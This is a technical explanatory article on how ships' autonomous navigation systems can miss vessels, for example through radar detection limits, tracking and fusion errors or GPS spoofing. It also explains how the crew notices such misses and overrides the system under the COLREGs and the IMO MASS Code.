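# Overriding a ship's autonomous navigation system when the crew sees a collision risk it has missed

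## How a ship navigates autonomously and what its crew still does

An autonomous navigation system (ANS) combines sensors, software and steering controls, and can take a ship along its route and around other ships without a person at the helm. It can do this only under conditions its designers have specified, and the merchant ships that use one in 2026 generally still carry a crew. One of the crew's tasks is to override the system, or take control from it, when it is about to steer into danger. Sometimes the system alerts the crew that a person is needed. Overriding is harder when the system has missed another vessel or misjudged it, because there is no alert and a crew member has to notice the danger and act unprompted.

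Suppose, for example, that a cargo ship about 200 metres long is heading north at 18 knots under an ANS on a clear afternoon. (A knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, per hour, so the ship covers 0.3 nautical miles every minute.) Two nautical miles ahead and a little to the right, a small fishing boat with no transponder is towing its net slowly westward across the ship's path. The officer of the watch, the deck officer in charge of navigation at that hour on the master's behalf, sees the boat through the bridge window. She then checks the ANS traffic display, which shows open water, a straight course line and no alarm.

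### From the autopilot to the ANS

Automatic steering is an old technology, and most of it is not designed to avoid other ships. An autopilot moves the rudder to hold a compass heading, even when wind or current pushes the ship sideways off its route. Track control corrects this drift by comparing the ship's position with the planned route and steering back to it. ST Sailing, a track pilot used on inland waters, runs on some 200 vessels and has logged more than 315,000 sailing hours, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Technology Launches ST Sailing Pro, Introducing Automatic Propulsion Control*. A newer version also sets the engine power needed to arrive on time, but the captain still supervises throughout.

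With decision support, the software watches the traffic and a person steers. The software detects vessels, estimates the risk and warns the officer, and some products also suggest a manoeuvre. *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the shipowner Seaspan took one such product, Orca AI's watchkeeping assistant, from limited trials to 100 ships.

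An ANS monitors the ship's surroundings, chooses how to avoid collisions and steers the ship. *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), by the Japanese shipping company NYK, describes the system the company chose for a new car carrier. The system gathers information through image recognition and automatic analysis of radar targets, displays the collision risks, plans how to avoid them and carries out the manoeuvre. The crew can switch to manual steering immediately.

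The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines an ANS in similar terms in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code in effect since 1 July 2026. A ship counts as a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) if autonomous or remotely operated technology replaces or augments work that the crew would otherwise do; more automation alone is not enough. Trade names are a poor guide. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai Samho, Avikus and ClassNK Sign Autonomous Navigation System MOU* (2026) calls HINAS Control, made by the Korean firm Avikus, an "autonomous navigation solution", while its *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* says Avikus offers an "autonomous navigation support system". How much of the job the ship's operator lets the software do matters more to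 the officer than what the system is called.

In the fishing-boat case, all of these devices would keep the ship heading toward the boat. With a plain autopilot, the officer knows that only her own lookout will detect it. But if an ANS has turned the ship correctly for dozens of other vessels, she can reasonably suppose for a while that it is about to turn for this one too.

### What the system measures and calculates

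Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure the distance and direction of whatever reflects them. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and position to others nearby. Satellite positioning gives the ship's own position on the chart. Cameras with image-recognition software detect vessels by their appearance.

The software uses repeated measurements to estimate each vessel's position and motion, then calculates two numbers that navigators used long before ANS existed. The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is how near the two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is the time remaining until they are that close.

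Write **r** for the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and **v** for its velocity relative to one's own ship. After a time t the separation is **r** + **v**t. Its length is smallest at the moment when the separation stands at right angles to the relative velocity, so that (**r** + **v**t)·**v** = 0. Solving for t gives

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

DCPA = |**r** + **v** · TCPA|

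Put the fishing boat 2 miles north and 0.33 miles east of the ship, moving west at 3 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, **r** = (0.33, 2) miles and **v** = (−3, −18) knots. Then **r**·**v** = −36.99 and |**v**|² = 333, so TCPA is 0.111 hours, or 6 minutes 40 seconds. DCPA comes to about 6 metres. The formulas treat both vessels as points, and for a ship 200 metres long a figure of 6 metres means a collision. (A negative TCPA would mean that the closest point already lay behind them.)

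A typical system raises an alarm when both numbers fall below limits set by the maker or the crew. If a boat is missing from the system's picture, the system has no **r** or **v** for it and cannot calculate a DCPA, so it gives no warning, not even a borderline one.

### What the collision regulations require

The officer has no calculated values either, but she does have rules written for people who judge by sight. The collision regulations (COLREGs) of 1972 apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. The wording of Rules 2, 5, 7 and 8 below follows the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

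Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight and hearing as well as by every other means that suits the circumstances. Rule 7 requires every vessel to use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." It also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. Under the same rule, there is a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, which the crew can check without the ANS.

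The fishing boat meets that test. It bears a little over 9 degrees to the right of north when the officer first sees it, and three minutes later, at just over half the distance, its bearing is the same. The empty screen is at most a reason for doubt, and under Rule 7 the officer must assume a risk of collision if there is any doubt.

Under Rule 8, where circumstances allow, a ship should take positive avoiding action in ample time and make any change of course or speed large enough for the other vessel to notice readily by eye or radar. A series of small changes is poor practice. The action must let the vessels pass at a safe distance, and a ship that needs more time to assess the situation must slow down or stop.

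When two ships meet, the rules usually make one the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other the stand-on vessel, which at first holds its course and speed. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, these rules impose responsibilities and do not grant a right of way. Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking proper action, and must do so when the two are so close that the give-way vessel cannot prevent a collision alone. Here the boat is trawling, so the cargo ship has to give way. The skipper has good reason to hold course and wait for the cargo ship to turn, so each minute the ANS fails to act also leaves the boat less time to avoid a collision.

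Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution that ordinary good seamanship requires. Immediate danger can also make it necessary to depart from the rules.

### Where the crew is

The officer in the running case sees the boat because she is standing at a window. Not every staffing arrangement puts somebody there.

The arrangement closest to ordinary practice keeps an officer on the bridge while the ANS steers. NYK's car carrier works this way: the system avoids collisions and groundings under the crew's supervision. The number of watchkeepers may still fall. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the MEGURI2040 programme from an NYK group company, says in NYK's account that a coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six navigation watchkeepers, two on each of three watches. He plans for the system to replace one of each pair. The remaining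 officer would then be the only human lookout, and Kuwahara, a former seafarer, stresses how limited visual lookout is at night and how eyesight and concentration decline with age. Supporters of the programme also cite an estimate that human error causes about 80% of maritime accidents. That estimate leaves out the accidents that watchkeepers prevented, so it cannot show what a ship loses when it sails with fewer of them.

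In a second arrangement, the bridge is empty for part of the voyage and the crew comes when called. Kuwahara describes the MEGURI2040 concept this way: the crew stays aboard and steps in when traffic is dense, when the risk of collision rises sharply or when the system becomes less stable. A Korean and American group is studying a deep-sea version. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, Avikus and the classification society ABS (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships) signed an agreement in June for a concept study on a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. The bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passages, and Polaris will use data from real crew operations, including response times, to set the limits of those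 conditions. The plan depends heavily on the system calling the crew when they are needed. If it missed the fishing boat during an unmanned period, it would not call them, and nobody would be on the bridge to see the boat.

The third possibility is an operator ashore. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes uncrewed vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators on land when they need support, with one shore crew able to monitor several vessels. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, gives a commercial example from his own company, Ocean Infinity, whose coastal surveillance work in the Middle East can put several vessels under one control centre at once. An operator ashore can see the fishing boat only through the ship's own cameras and radar.

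A shore centre may also have no controls for the ship. The MASS Code uses the term remote operations centre (ROC) only for a place from which people can operate at least some of the ship's functions. The Japanese programme has two shore centres. Their staff monitor and support the ships but do not intervene in the autonomous navigation, according to *自動運航船を“動く技術”から“使える技術”へ*, an ITmedia article in the Japanese technology press. Any override on those ships therefore has to happen on board.

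### Answering a call and acting without one

Designers set limits in advance that determine whether the system calls the crew. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which it works as intended, including sea area, wind, wave height and faults in its own parts. The operational envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and cannot do under autonomous or remote operation, including which tasks fall to people. IMO uses the term "degraded state" when one system leaves its ODD but the ship as a whole stays within its OE. If the ship can no longer stay within its OE, it should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition that keeps it from doing harm, for instance by slowing down or stopping where that is safe.

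Under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD, and the ship should be able to notify the crew and any remote operators when it enters a fallback state. This kind of self-monitoring produces takeover requests, which are the system's signals for a person to take control.

In the case of the fishing boat, the weather is fine, the sensors report no fault, and traffic is light. A designer could well be right to argue that a small boat with no transponder lies outside the ODD, but the system would have to detect the boat to detect that it had left its ODD. It therefore doesn't enter a degraded or fallback state, and it makes no request.

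So the officer has to make an unprompted override, one that a person begins on their own judgement. A takeover request would have alerted her that something was wrong and marked when to start acting, and a good one would have shown her where to look. Without one, she must work all of this out herself, while the display suggests that she is mistaken. Either overriding or holding back could be a mistake. A request would have indicated that the system needed help, but without that evidence she may interrupt a sound manoeuvre and perhaps make the situation worse.

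### What is in service in 2026

Japan probably has the most practical experience with certified ships on regular routes. MEGURI2040, a programme that The Nippon Foundation launched in February 2020 and largely pays for, has four ships in commercial operation. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) gives their routes and the months in which they passed the transport ministry's inspection, and an August update by the foundation (2026) gives their sizes.

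| Ship | Type and size | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger and car ferry, 942 gross tons, 66 m | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship, 5,689 gross tons, 135 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with calls between | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship, 11,413 gross tons, 174 m | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
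| Mikage | Container ship, 749 gross tons, 65 m | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

Only Genbu was built as an autonomous ship; the others were converted. It combines cameras with radar, can berth automatically, and entered regular service on 30 January 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026).

The foundation describes all four as equivalent to "Level 4", a term borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars because the IMO is still discussing definitions for ships. A Level 4 ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions, but it may still have people on board. The August update refers to making half of Japan's coastal fleet "crewless" by 2040, whereas the March announcement sets the goal as autonomous navigation on half of domestic shipping. Kuwahara's description of people remaining on the ship fits the March wording much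 better.

Certification is also weak evidence of how often a crew lets the system steer. Japan inspects these ships in two stages. After the first, people must still take part in every task of the ANS. Passing the second allows the ship to operate autonomously with its own crew and no developers on board. Olympia Dream Seto passed the two stages in July and December 2025, but its operator intended to make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew was more familiar with them, according to a report carried by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

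Elsewhere, there are mostly products that operate with a person on watch, plus studies of what might come next. Avikus's system has type approval from the classification society DNV and is standard equipment on HD Hyundai's new ships. On 16 September 2026, Avikus, the HD Hyundai Samho shipyard and the Japanese classification society ClassNK agreed to assess it for an autonomous-navigation notation on a gas carrier under construction, according to PortNews' *HD Hyundai Samho, Avikus and ClassNK test autonomous navigation* (2026). A Samsung system is to run on an Evergreen ship, though that project aims to measure fuel savings and emissions, according to MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026).

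There are still few ships with nobody on board, according to IMO (2026), although successful trials are increasing. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, expects conventional crewed ships to dominate for the foreseeable future. So for the next several years, the person who overrides an ANS on a merchant ship will usually be a seafarer aboard it. Hokuren Maru No. 2 may be the hardest everyday test of this arrangement, because its route, roughly 1,600 kilometres round trip, is known for thick fog and heavy fishing-boat traffic.

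## How the system's picture comes to differ from what is really around the ship

An ANS steers by a list of the vessels it has found, with an estimated position, course, speed and type for each. The system works in stages. Sensors collect signals, detection software picks possible objects out of them, and tracking software links successive detections into moving objects. Fusion combines the tracks from different sensors, classification gives each object a type, prediction estimates where it will go, and a planner chooses the manoeuvre. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can affect how the ship steers.

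Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud examined this chain for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (2020). They consider reliability most important at the detection stage, because analysis, planning and steering all depend on detection. One of their main concerns is that a system may miss an object and have no indication that it did.

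### Sensing and detection

A radar receives echoes from vessels mixed with electronic noise and reflections from waves (sea clutter). Detection software compares the strength of each return with a threshold and passes on whatever exceeds it. A small wooden or fibreglass boat reflects much less than a steel ship, and its echo may be no stronger than that of the waves around it. Lowering the threshold detects more boats but also causes more false detections from waves.

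A textbook model of a fluctuating echo shows how steep the trade is. If S is the average ratio of echo power to background power and P(false) is the chance that background alone crosses the threshold, the chance of detecting the boat on one sweep is

P(detect) = P(false)^(1/(1+S))

Suppose a radar's detection threshold is set so that background crosses it once in a million tries, and a boat 2 miles away returns an echo averaging 80 times the background power (S = 80). The radar detects the boat on 84% of sweeps. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so at 4 miles S drops to 5 and the radar detects the boat on only 10% of sweeps. Lowering the threshold so that background crosses it a hundred times as often raises this to only 22%. If the radar checks a million cells per sweep, it also raises the number of false detections per sweep from about one to about a hundred. Real sea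 clutter is often more irregular than in this model.

Masts, cranes and stacked containers block the radar beam and create blind sectors. A mast half a metre wide, 10 metres from the antenna, casts a shadow of about 3 degrees, which is roughly 185 metres across at 2 nautical miles. Most vessels soon move out of such a narrow shadow, but one on a collision course keeps a constant bearing. If the ship also holds its heading, that vessel can stay in the shadow for the whole approach.

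AIS has a simpler weakness, which is that it does not show the trawler, which has no transponder, or any vessel whose crew has switched its transponder off. A transponder can also send a wrong position or data for a vessel that does not exist. A ship that turns to avoid a nonexistent vessel does so needlessly and may turn towards a real one.

A detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises in the ship's camera images. A boat 12 metres long, seen side-on from 2 miles, spans less than a fifth of a degree, or about six pixels on a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view. Darkness, spray or glare from a low sun can hide even those pixels, and the sun stays on nearly the same bearing during the approach. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train detectors on a narrow list of object types, and how the detectors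 become unreliable when something outside that list appears.

Some ships add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but Øie and colleagues still expect radar, lidar and AIS to miss leisure craft, submerged containers and fishing gear at times. They describe a weak radar echo in high seas that appears and then vanishes. An operator ashore would have to search a large area of rough water for its source, using only the cameras.

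### Tracking and combining the sources

One detection gives a position but no course, so a tracker waits for several. If it requires three detections in five sweeps, the boat in the radar example gets a track 97% of the time at 2 miles and less than 1% of the time at 4 miles, assuming the sweeps are independent. The radar may therefore detect the boat several times before anything appears on the traffic display.

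Once a track exists, the software predicts where the vessel should be on the next sweep, looks for a detection near that point, and corrects the track's position and velocity by part of the difference. The search area is called a gate. If two boats pass close together, both detections may fall in both gates. The tracker can then attach each detection to the wrong boat, which swaps their courses and speeds on the display, or it can merge them into one track and lose one of the boats.

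Slow vessels are hard to track accurately. In one minute, a ship at 15 knots covers 463 metres and a boat at 3 knots covers 93. If two position measurements taken a minute apart are each 20 metres off to the side, in opposite directions, the calculated course will be wrong by about 5 degrees for the ship and 23 degrees for the boat. Averaging over many sweeps reduces these errors, but it also makes the tracker slower to follow a real turn.

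Fusion software combines the tracks from radar, AIS and cameras into a single picture. To do this, it first has to decide which tracks belong to the same vessel. A small boat beside a large ship may disappear from the picture at this step if the software treats the boat's radar echo as part of the ship that is sending AIS reports.

The usual way to combine two independent measurements of the same position is to weight each by the inverse square of its expected error. If the software expects an error of 10 metres from AIS and 100 metres from radar, it gives AIS 99% of the weight. Now if the AIS position is 200 metres wrong and the radar position is correct, the two are still close enough for the software to combine them, and the fused position is 198 metres wrong. The radar measurement barely affects the result because the software set the weights from the errors it expected.

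### A 10-degree error in course

Two ships 6 nautical miles apart are meeting exactly head-on, each at 15 knots. The true DCPA is zero, and because they are closing at 30 knots, the true TCPA is 12 minutes. One ship's ANS has the other's position and speed right but estimates its course 10 degrees wrong. At this distance, a shift of less than half a degree in the bearing error between two readings a minute apart is enough to cause that.

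Because the speeds are equal, the relative velocity swings by half the course error, or 5 degrees. At distance R and with a course error ε, the apparent passing distance is

DCPA = R · sin(ε/2) = 6 · sin 5° = 0.52 miles

The calculated TCPA is still 12 minutes. Assume that the alarm sounds only when DCPA and TCPA are both below their limits, and that the DCPA limit is 0.5 miles. TCPA is below its limit, but the calculated DCPA is 0.02 miles too large, so no alarm sounds. The software has applied the formula correctly, but to a wrong course.

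If the error stays at 10 degrees, it keeps the alarm silent for only about half a minute, because the apparent DCPA shrinks with the distance and reaches 0.5 miles when the ships are 5.74 miles apart. If the crew has set a TCPA limit of 11 minutes, the error does not affect the alarm. The error would have to grow to 19 degrees to keep the alarm silent at 3 miles, and to 60 degrees at 1 mile.

So the more serious risk from such an error may be an early decision based on it. If the wrong course makes the other ship appear to be passing clear to starboard, the planner may hold course or turn slightly to port to widen the gap. The COLREGs require two power-driven ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, so if the planner turned to port, the other ship would be turning towards the same side.

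### False satellite positions

A sideways error in position is worse than an error in course because it may not shrink as the ships approach. If the system keeps showing a ship on a collision course 0.52 miles to one side of its true position, the apparent DCPA stays at 0.52 miles until the ships collide.

Interference with satellite navigation can make the system's picture wrong. Jamming blocks the satellites' weak signals, and a receiver that loses its position can normally report the loss. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver reports a wrong position that looks normal. Christensen and colleagues count both among the technical failures that designers can foresee, and cite Bhatti and Humphreys (2017), who demonstrated hostile control of a ship with false GPS signals.

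Suppose spoofing shifts the ship's calculated position 0.52 miles too far west, while an approaching ship broadcasts its true position by AIS. The software subtracts one position from the other and so places the approaching ship 0.52 miles too far east. Radar avoids this error because it measures distance and bearing from the ship's antenna. A large steel ship dead ahead would appear there on radar, and the software could raise an alarm for the echo even if it failed to match it with the AIS report. For a small vessel with a transponder but a weak echo, the software may have only the AIS report.

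Spoofing would not change where the trawler appears in the system's picture, since only radar and cameras could detect it. Interference also affects the traffic around the ship. A vessel with a spoofed receiver broadcasts its false position to everyone nearby, and an ANS may use that position even when its own satellite reception is good.

### Seeing an object and missing what it means

Classification assigns a type to a tracked or photographed object. Øie and colleagues argue that a wrong type may be more dangerous than none. A system that cannot classify an object can request help, but one that mistakes a fishing vessel for a cargo ship continues its analysis, and the operator has no cue to check the classification.

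The trawler is crossing from the right, so the cargo ship would have to give way even if the ANS had misclassified it as an ordinary motor vessel. The error would matter if the trawler were crossing from the left, heading east. An ordinary motor vessel in that position would have to keep clear of the cargo ship, but the cargo ship must give way to a vessel that is trawling. An ANS that had misclassified the trawler would instead hold course and wait for it to turn.

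Some hazards can't be recognized from position and speed alone. A blue-and-white flag on a buoy can mean that divers are in the water. Collision-avoidance software that treats the buoy as a small fixed obstacle may steer the ship clear of it but close enough to kill a diver.

Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and text and answer in text, could recognise such hazards. They used 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires, and signs such as keep-out notices. The scenes with flags and people were real, photographed from a 5-metre research vessel in Norway. An image generator made the fire and sign scenes by editing photographs taken from the same vessel. Each model had to state what it saw, why it mattered and what to do. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 against descriptions written by people, with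 half the weight on recognising the hazard.

GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.866, at a setting that took about 59 seconds per image. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 in under 6 seconds. Scores varied widely between hazards. On diver flags, the best model scored 0.615 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.072. Several models mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker. Some of the failed answers still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, but that is sensible advice almost anywhere in a harbour, so it doesn't show that the model recognised the flag.

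In the next experiment, software marked up to 15 short, straight paths over water on the camera image, and the model chose one or chose to stay put. At least 11 people judged the options for each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. The table compares the most successful model, GPT-5 at its "low" reasoning setting, with two rules that ignore the meaning of the scene.

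| Hazard, ten scenes each | Images | Best recognition score of any model | Acceptable choices: GPT-5 low | Always stay put | Always take the path furthest right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diver flag | Real | 0.615 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | Real | 0.957 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Fire | AI-edited | 0.985 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Sign | AI-edited | 0.990 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The model made 27 acceptable choices out of 40, compared with 18 for staying put and 20 for going right. Its advantage over the rule of going right comes entirely from the edited images. On the 20 real scenes, the rule made 14 acceptable choices and the model made 11, though the model picked the option people liked best in 6 of those scenes and the rule in only 1. Even on all 40 scenes the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the study is stronger evidence that the model is promising than that it is better than these alternatives.

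GPT-4.1's descriptions were among the best, but its choices scored exactly the same as staying put for all four hazards. Describing a danger well and choosing a path around it seem to be quite separate skills. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well read the flag better.

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated the vessel moving at 1 knot. After a minute, GPT-5's choices had increased the distance from the fire by an average of 3.5 metres, whereas holding course had reduced it by 4.3 metres. Much of the average gain came from the best scene, where the distance grew by 19.5 metres. In the worst scene, the vessel ended up 0.9 metres closer to the fire.

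The team then ran the system five times on the water, with a diver flag on a blue buoy. A person raised the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and the vessel began to carry it out before an operator ashore took over by joystick. These runs tested the response to an alert but could not show whether the system would have noticed the flag by itself.

The researchers also used the same five runs to study the operators. Three had never driven a boat, two had some boating experience, and none had driven a boat remotely. The researchers told them to imagine being responsible for several autonomous ferries and having to take control when an anomaly arose, but did not say what the anomaly would be. All five at least partly identified the problem, took over safely and brought the vessel to the nearest dock.

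The participants' comments were less reassuring. Several did not know whether the software was already steering or only making a suggestion. Those who watched the camera view tended to miss the map marker showing where the system had found the hazard, and those who watched the map paid less attention to the scene. They found the model's explanation too long to read when they had to act, and asked for short labels on the camera image. The test offers useful design advice, but with five people from inside the organisation and one scenario, it gives little evidence of how a professional crew would perform, and none of how they would do without an alert.

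### Predicting the other vessel and choosing a manoeuvre

The system predicts each vessel's likely path from its position, velocity and type. The simplest method extends the present course in a straight line. This fails when the other vessel turns, and a fishing boat may turn at any time to follow its catch. A more elaborate method adds the turn that the rules require. In the concept that Øie and colleagues examined, the designers program the system to assume that other vessels follow the COLREGs. If the watchkeeper on a give-way vessel has fallen asleep, the system will wrongly predict for some time that the vessel is about to turn.

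The planner takes the predicted paths and chooses a course and speed. In one common method, described by Christensen and colleagues, the software simulates a fixed set of possible manoeuvres and gives each a score that combines the risk of collision, penalties for breaking the COLREGs, and the effort of manoeuvring. At every step, it repeats this and carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

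If the trawler is missing from the system's list, the system calculates that holding course carries no collision risk, breaks no rule and takes no effort, so it gives that option the best possible score. No alternative scores close enough to suggest to anyone that the decision is doubtful.

A planner can also fail when its picture of the surroundings is complete. The COLREGs use terms that call for judgement, such as "ample time", which designers have to turn into numbers. Øie and colleagues expect the rules to conflict in some encounters and the software to weigh them wrongly in others. They also doubt that designers can easily define when the system should request help with such cases. If the threshold is too high, the request comes when the ships are already close.

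### Why the ship does not enter a fallback state

To put a ship into a fallback state automatically when it leaves its operational envelope, software has to compare the envelope with its own estimate of the conditions. If the estimate is wrong, the comparison will be wrong too.

A system's envelope can properly include fine weather, coastal water and small craft, because the system handles them correctly nearly every time. The missed trawler is then well inside the envelope. Even an observer with perfect information would judge that the ship had not left it, so there is no departure to detect. In some cases, the boat may instead have been outside what the system could handle because the designers drew the envelope badly.

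The example alerts in IMO's Code follow the same logic. They include entering a fallback state, needing to enter one, being unable to enter one, equipment failure, and a critical system that has left its operational design domain or is about to. A working radar that misses a weak echo triggers none of these. Conventional alarms for dangerous targets remain in use, but they work only if the system has detected the target.

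Elsewhere the Code sets a higher standard, under which an ANS should maintain adequate situational awareness, continuously monitor the information needed for safe navigation, and predict what will happen next. This gives the authority that approves the ship a reason to demand thorough tests, but the ship at sea still has no correct picture against which to check its own. The Code also defines an "unsafe state", which includes exceeding capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. A ship heading for an undetected boat arguably fits that definition, but someone or something would still have to notice that the ship was in that state.

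Designers can base the limits on conditions the ship can measure. The limits could exclude fishing grounds, darkness or visibility below a certain distance, whether or not the system has detected a boat. The ship would then request a person or enter fallback based on its position and the time of day. This rule would be restrictive on some routes, and would probably exclude much of the passage of Hokuren Maru No. 2, with its fog and fishing boats. It would also produce many requests when no boat was there.

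### Could the system detect its own mistake?

Engineers have three main answers to the problem: estimate the uncertainty, detect unfamiliar situations, and use independent sensors. Each deals with part of it.

Uncertainty estimates work well for the head-on example. Suppose the tracker reports a standard error of 5 degrees for its course estimate, which at 6 miles corresponds to about 0.26 miles of DCPA. An alarm that allows for two standard errors treats the apparent 0.52 miles as possibly zero and sounds, but it also sounds for ships that will really pass a mile away. Øie and colleagues similarly recommend a confidence score for each classification and safety margins that reflect the uncertainty of the input data.

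However, the system has no uncertainty estimate for a boat it isn't tracking, though it could still estimate the chance that it has missed one. If a stretch of water contains a boat in 1% of cases, and the sensors miss half of such boats, then there is still about a 0.5% chance that a boat is there when the system shows none. That chance could justify a lower speed, but it doesn't provide a position to steer away from, and a ship that stopped whenever the chance was 0.5% would rarely reach its destination.

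Detecting unfamiliar situations is more ambitious. Christensen and colleagues adapted an existing method for this. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, describes each camera image in one sentence, and a second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, **e**, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The software compares it with the lists **e**ᵢ from 1,000 ordinary scenes and calculates

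anomaly score = 1 − max cos(**e**, **e**ᵢ)

where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The alarm sounds above 0.2375, a threshold that 95% of the ordinary scenes stay below when compared with the others.

The method flagged all ten artificial anomalies that the researchers tried, including a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers. It also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. Detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The system examines an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% false-alarm rate would mean 72 to 144 false alarms an hour if each image were independent. Successive images resemble each other, so the false alarms would come in clusters, but a crew would hardly tolerate anything close to that rate.

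A more serious problem is that the comparison uses only what the sentence contains. If GPT-4o misses a distant trawler, it will describe a calm sea with no traffic, which is a very familiar scene. If it mistakes a diver flag for a buoy, it will describe a harbour with a buoy. In the recognition test, which used different instructions, the same model scored 0.35 for identifying the hazard in the diver-flag scenes. The method can therefore probably catch strange things that the model detects, but the omissions that matter most here would make the scene look more ordinary.

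The third and strongest answer is to use independent sensors. A boat that is invisible to AIS may be obvious on radar, and a disagreement between two sensors can serve as a warning. Øie and colleagues recommend several different detection systems that check each other's results. Their fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, shows why this should help.

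The accident at the top of the fault tree is a failure to avoid a collision. The possible causes below it are failures to detect an object, analyse the situation, plan an action or carry it out, and a loss of supervision from shore. The detection branch combines the sensors with an AND gate, which means that as a group they miss an object only if radar, lidar, AIS and camera all miss it. If each sensor missed 10% of vessels, independently of the others, all four would miss one vessel in 10,000.

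The word "independently" carries that result. Suppose instead that one encounter in 100 is a hard case, such as a small boat without a transponder in poor visibility, and that each sensor misses 90% of these. To keep each sensor's overall miss rate at 10%, let it miss about 9.2% of the other encounters. The chance that all four miss is then

0.01 × 0.9⁴ + 0.99 × 0.092⁴ ≈ 0.0066

or about one in 150. Every sensor is exactly as good as before, but the combination fails 66 times as often, and nearly all of the failures involve the same kind of boat.

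In their fault tree, Øie and colleagues list poor visibility and software limitations as the reasons each of the four sensors might fail to detect an object. The entry for AIS looks like a mistake, since fog does not block radio broadcasts and AIS usually misses a vessel because the vessel has no working transponder. But weather and software can degrade several sensors at once. In the MASS Code, IMO says that safety measures should allow for foreseeable events that affect more than one system at the same time, as well as for single failures.

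The tree does not show how often an undetected boat will lead to a collision. Its developers, who built it from a two-day workshop with industry experts in October 2019, gave it no probabilities because they had no valid data and did not trust expert guesses. They designed it for one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore, who look after three uncrewed ships between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. An operator there could spot an unannounced failure only by watching all three ships constantly, which the study concludes is not feasible.

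## How a crew notices a danger that the system has missed

In the running case, the officer looked out of the window before she looked at the traffic display. If she had started with the display, which showed open water and no alarms, she would have had no reason to look up and might not have found the trawler until it was very close. A crew needs evidence from outside the system's list of vessels to notice what an ANS has missed, and it has to keep looking for that evidence during all the hours when the list is right.

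### Checks that do not use the system's list

The simplest check is for an officer to look outside. A 12-metre boat seen side-on from 2 miles spans about 11 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). A person with normal eyesight can separate details about one minute apart, so she can distinguish about 11 details across the boat with the naked eye and nearly 80 with binoculars that magnify seven times, compared with six pixels on the camera in the earlier example. At night she relies more on lights than on the boat's outline. Under the COLREGs a trawler shows a green light above a white one, so an officer who sees the pair knows that the vessel is trawling. In fog a trawler must sound one long blast and two short ones at least every two minutes. The officer may hear this from an open bridge wing when the cameras show only grey, although fog makes it hard to judge where a sound comes from.

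Next she applies the steady-bearing test from Rule 7 to find out whether the boat is on a collision course. For a vessel that will pass clear, the bearing changes at a rate that depends heavily on distance:

bearing change (radians per hour) = V · DCPA / R²

Here V is the relative speed in knots and R is the distance in nautical miles. For the ship and the trawler, V is 18.2 knots. If the trawler were going to pass half a mile clear, its bearing would change by 2.2 degrees a minute at 2 miles, which the officer could read off a compass almost at once. At 6 miles it would change by only 0.24 degrees a minute. She would need about four minutes to see a change of one degree, so a bearing that looks steady at long range is weak evidence of a collision course until she has watched it for a while.

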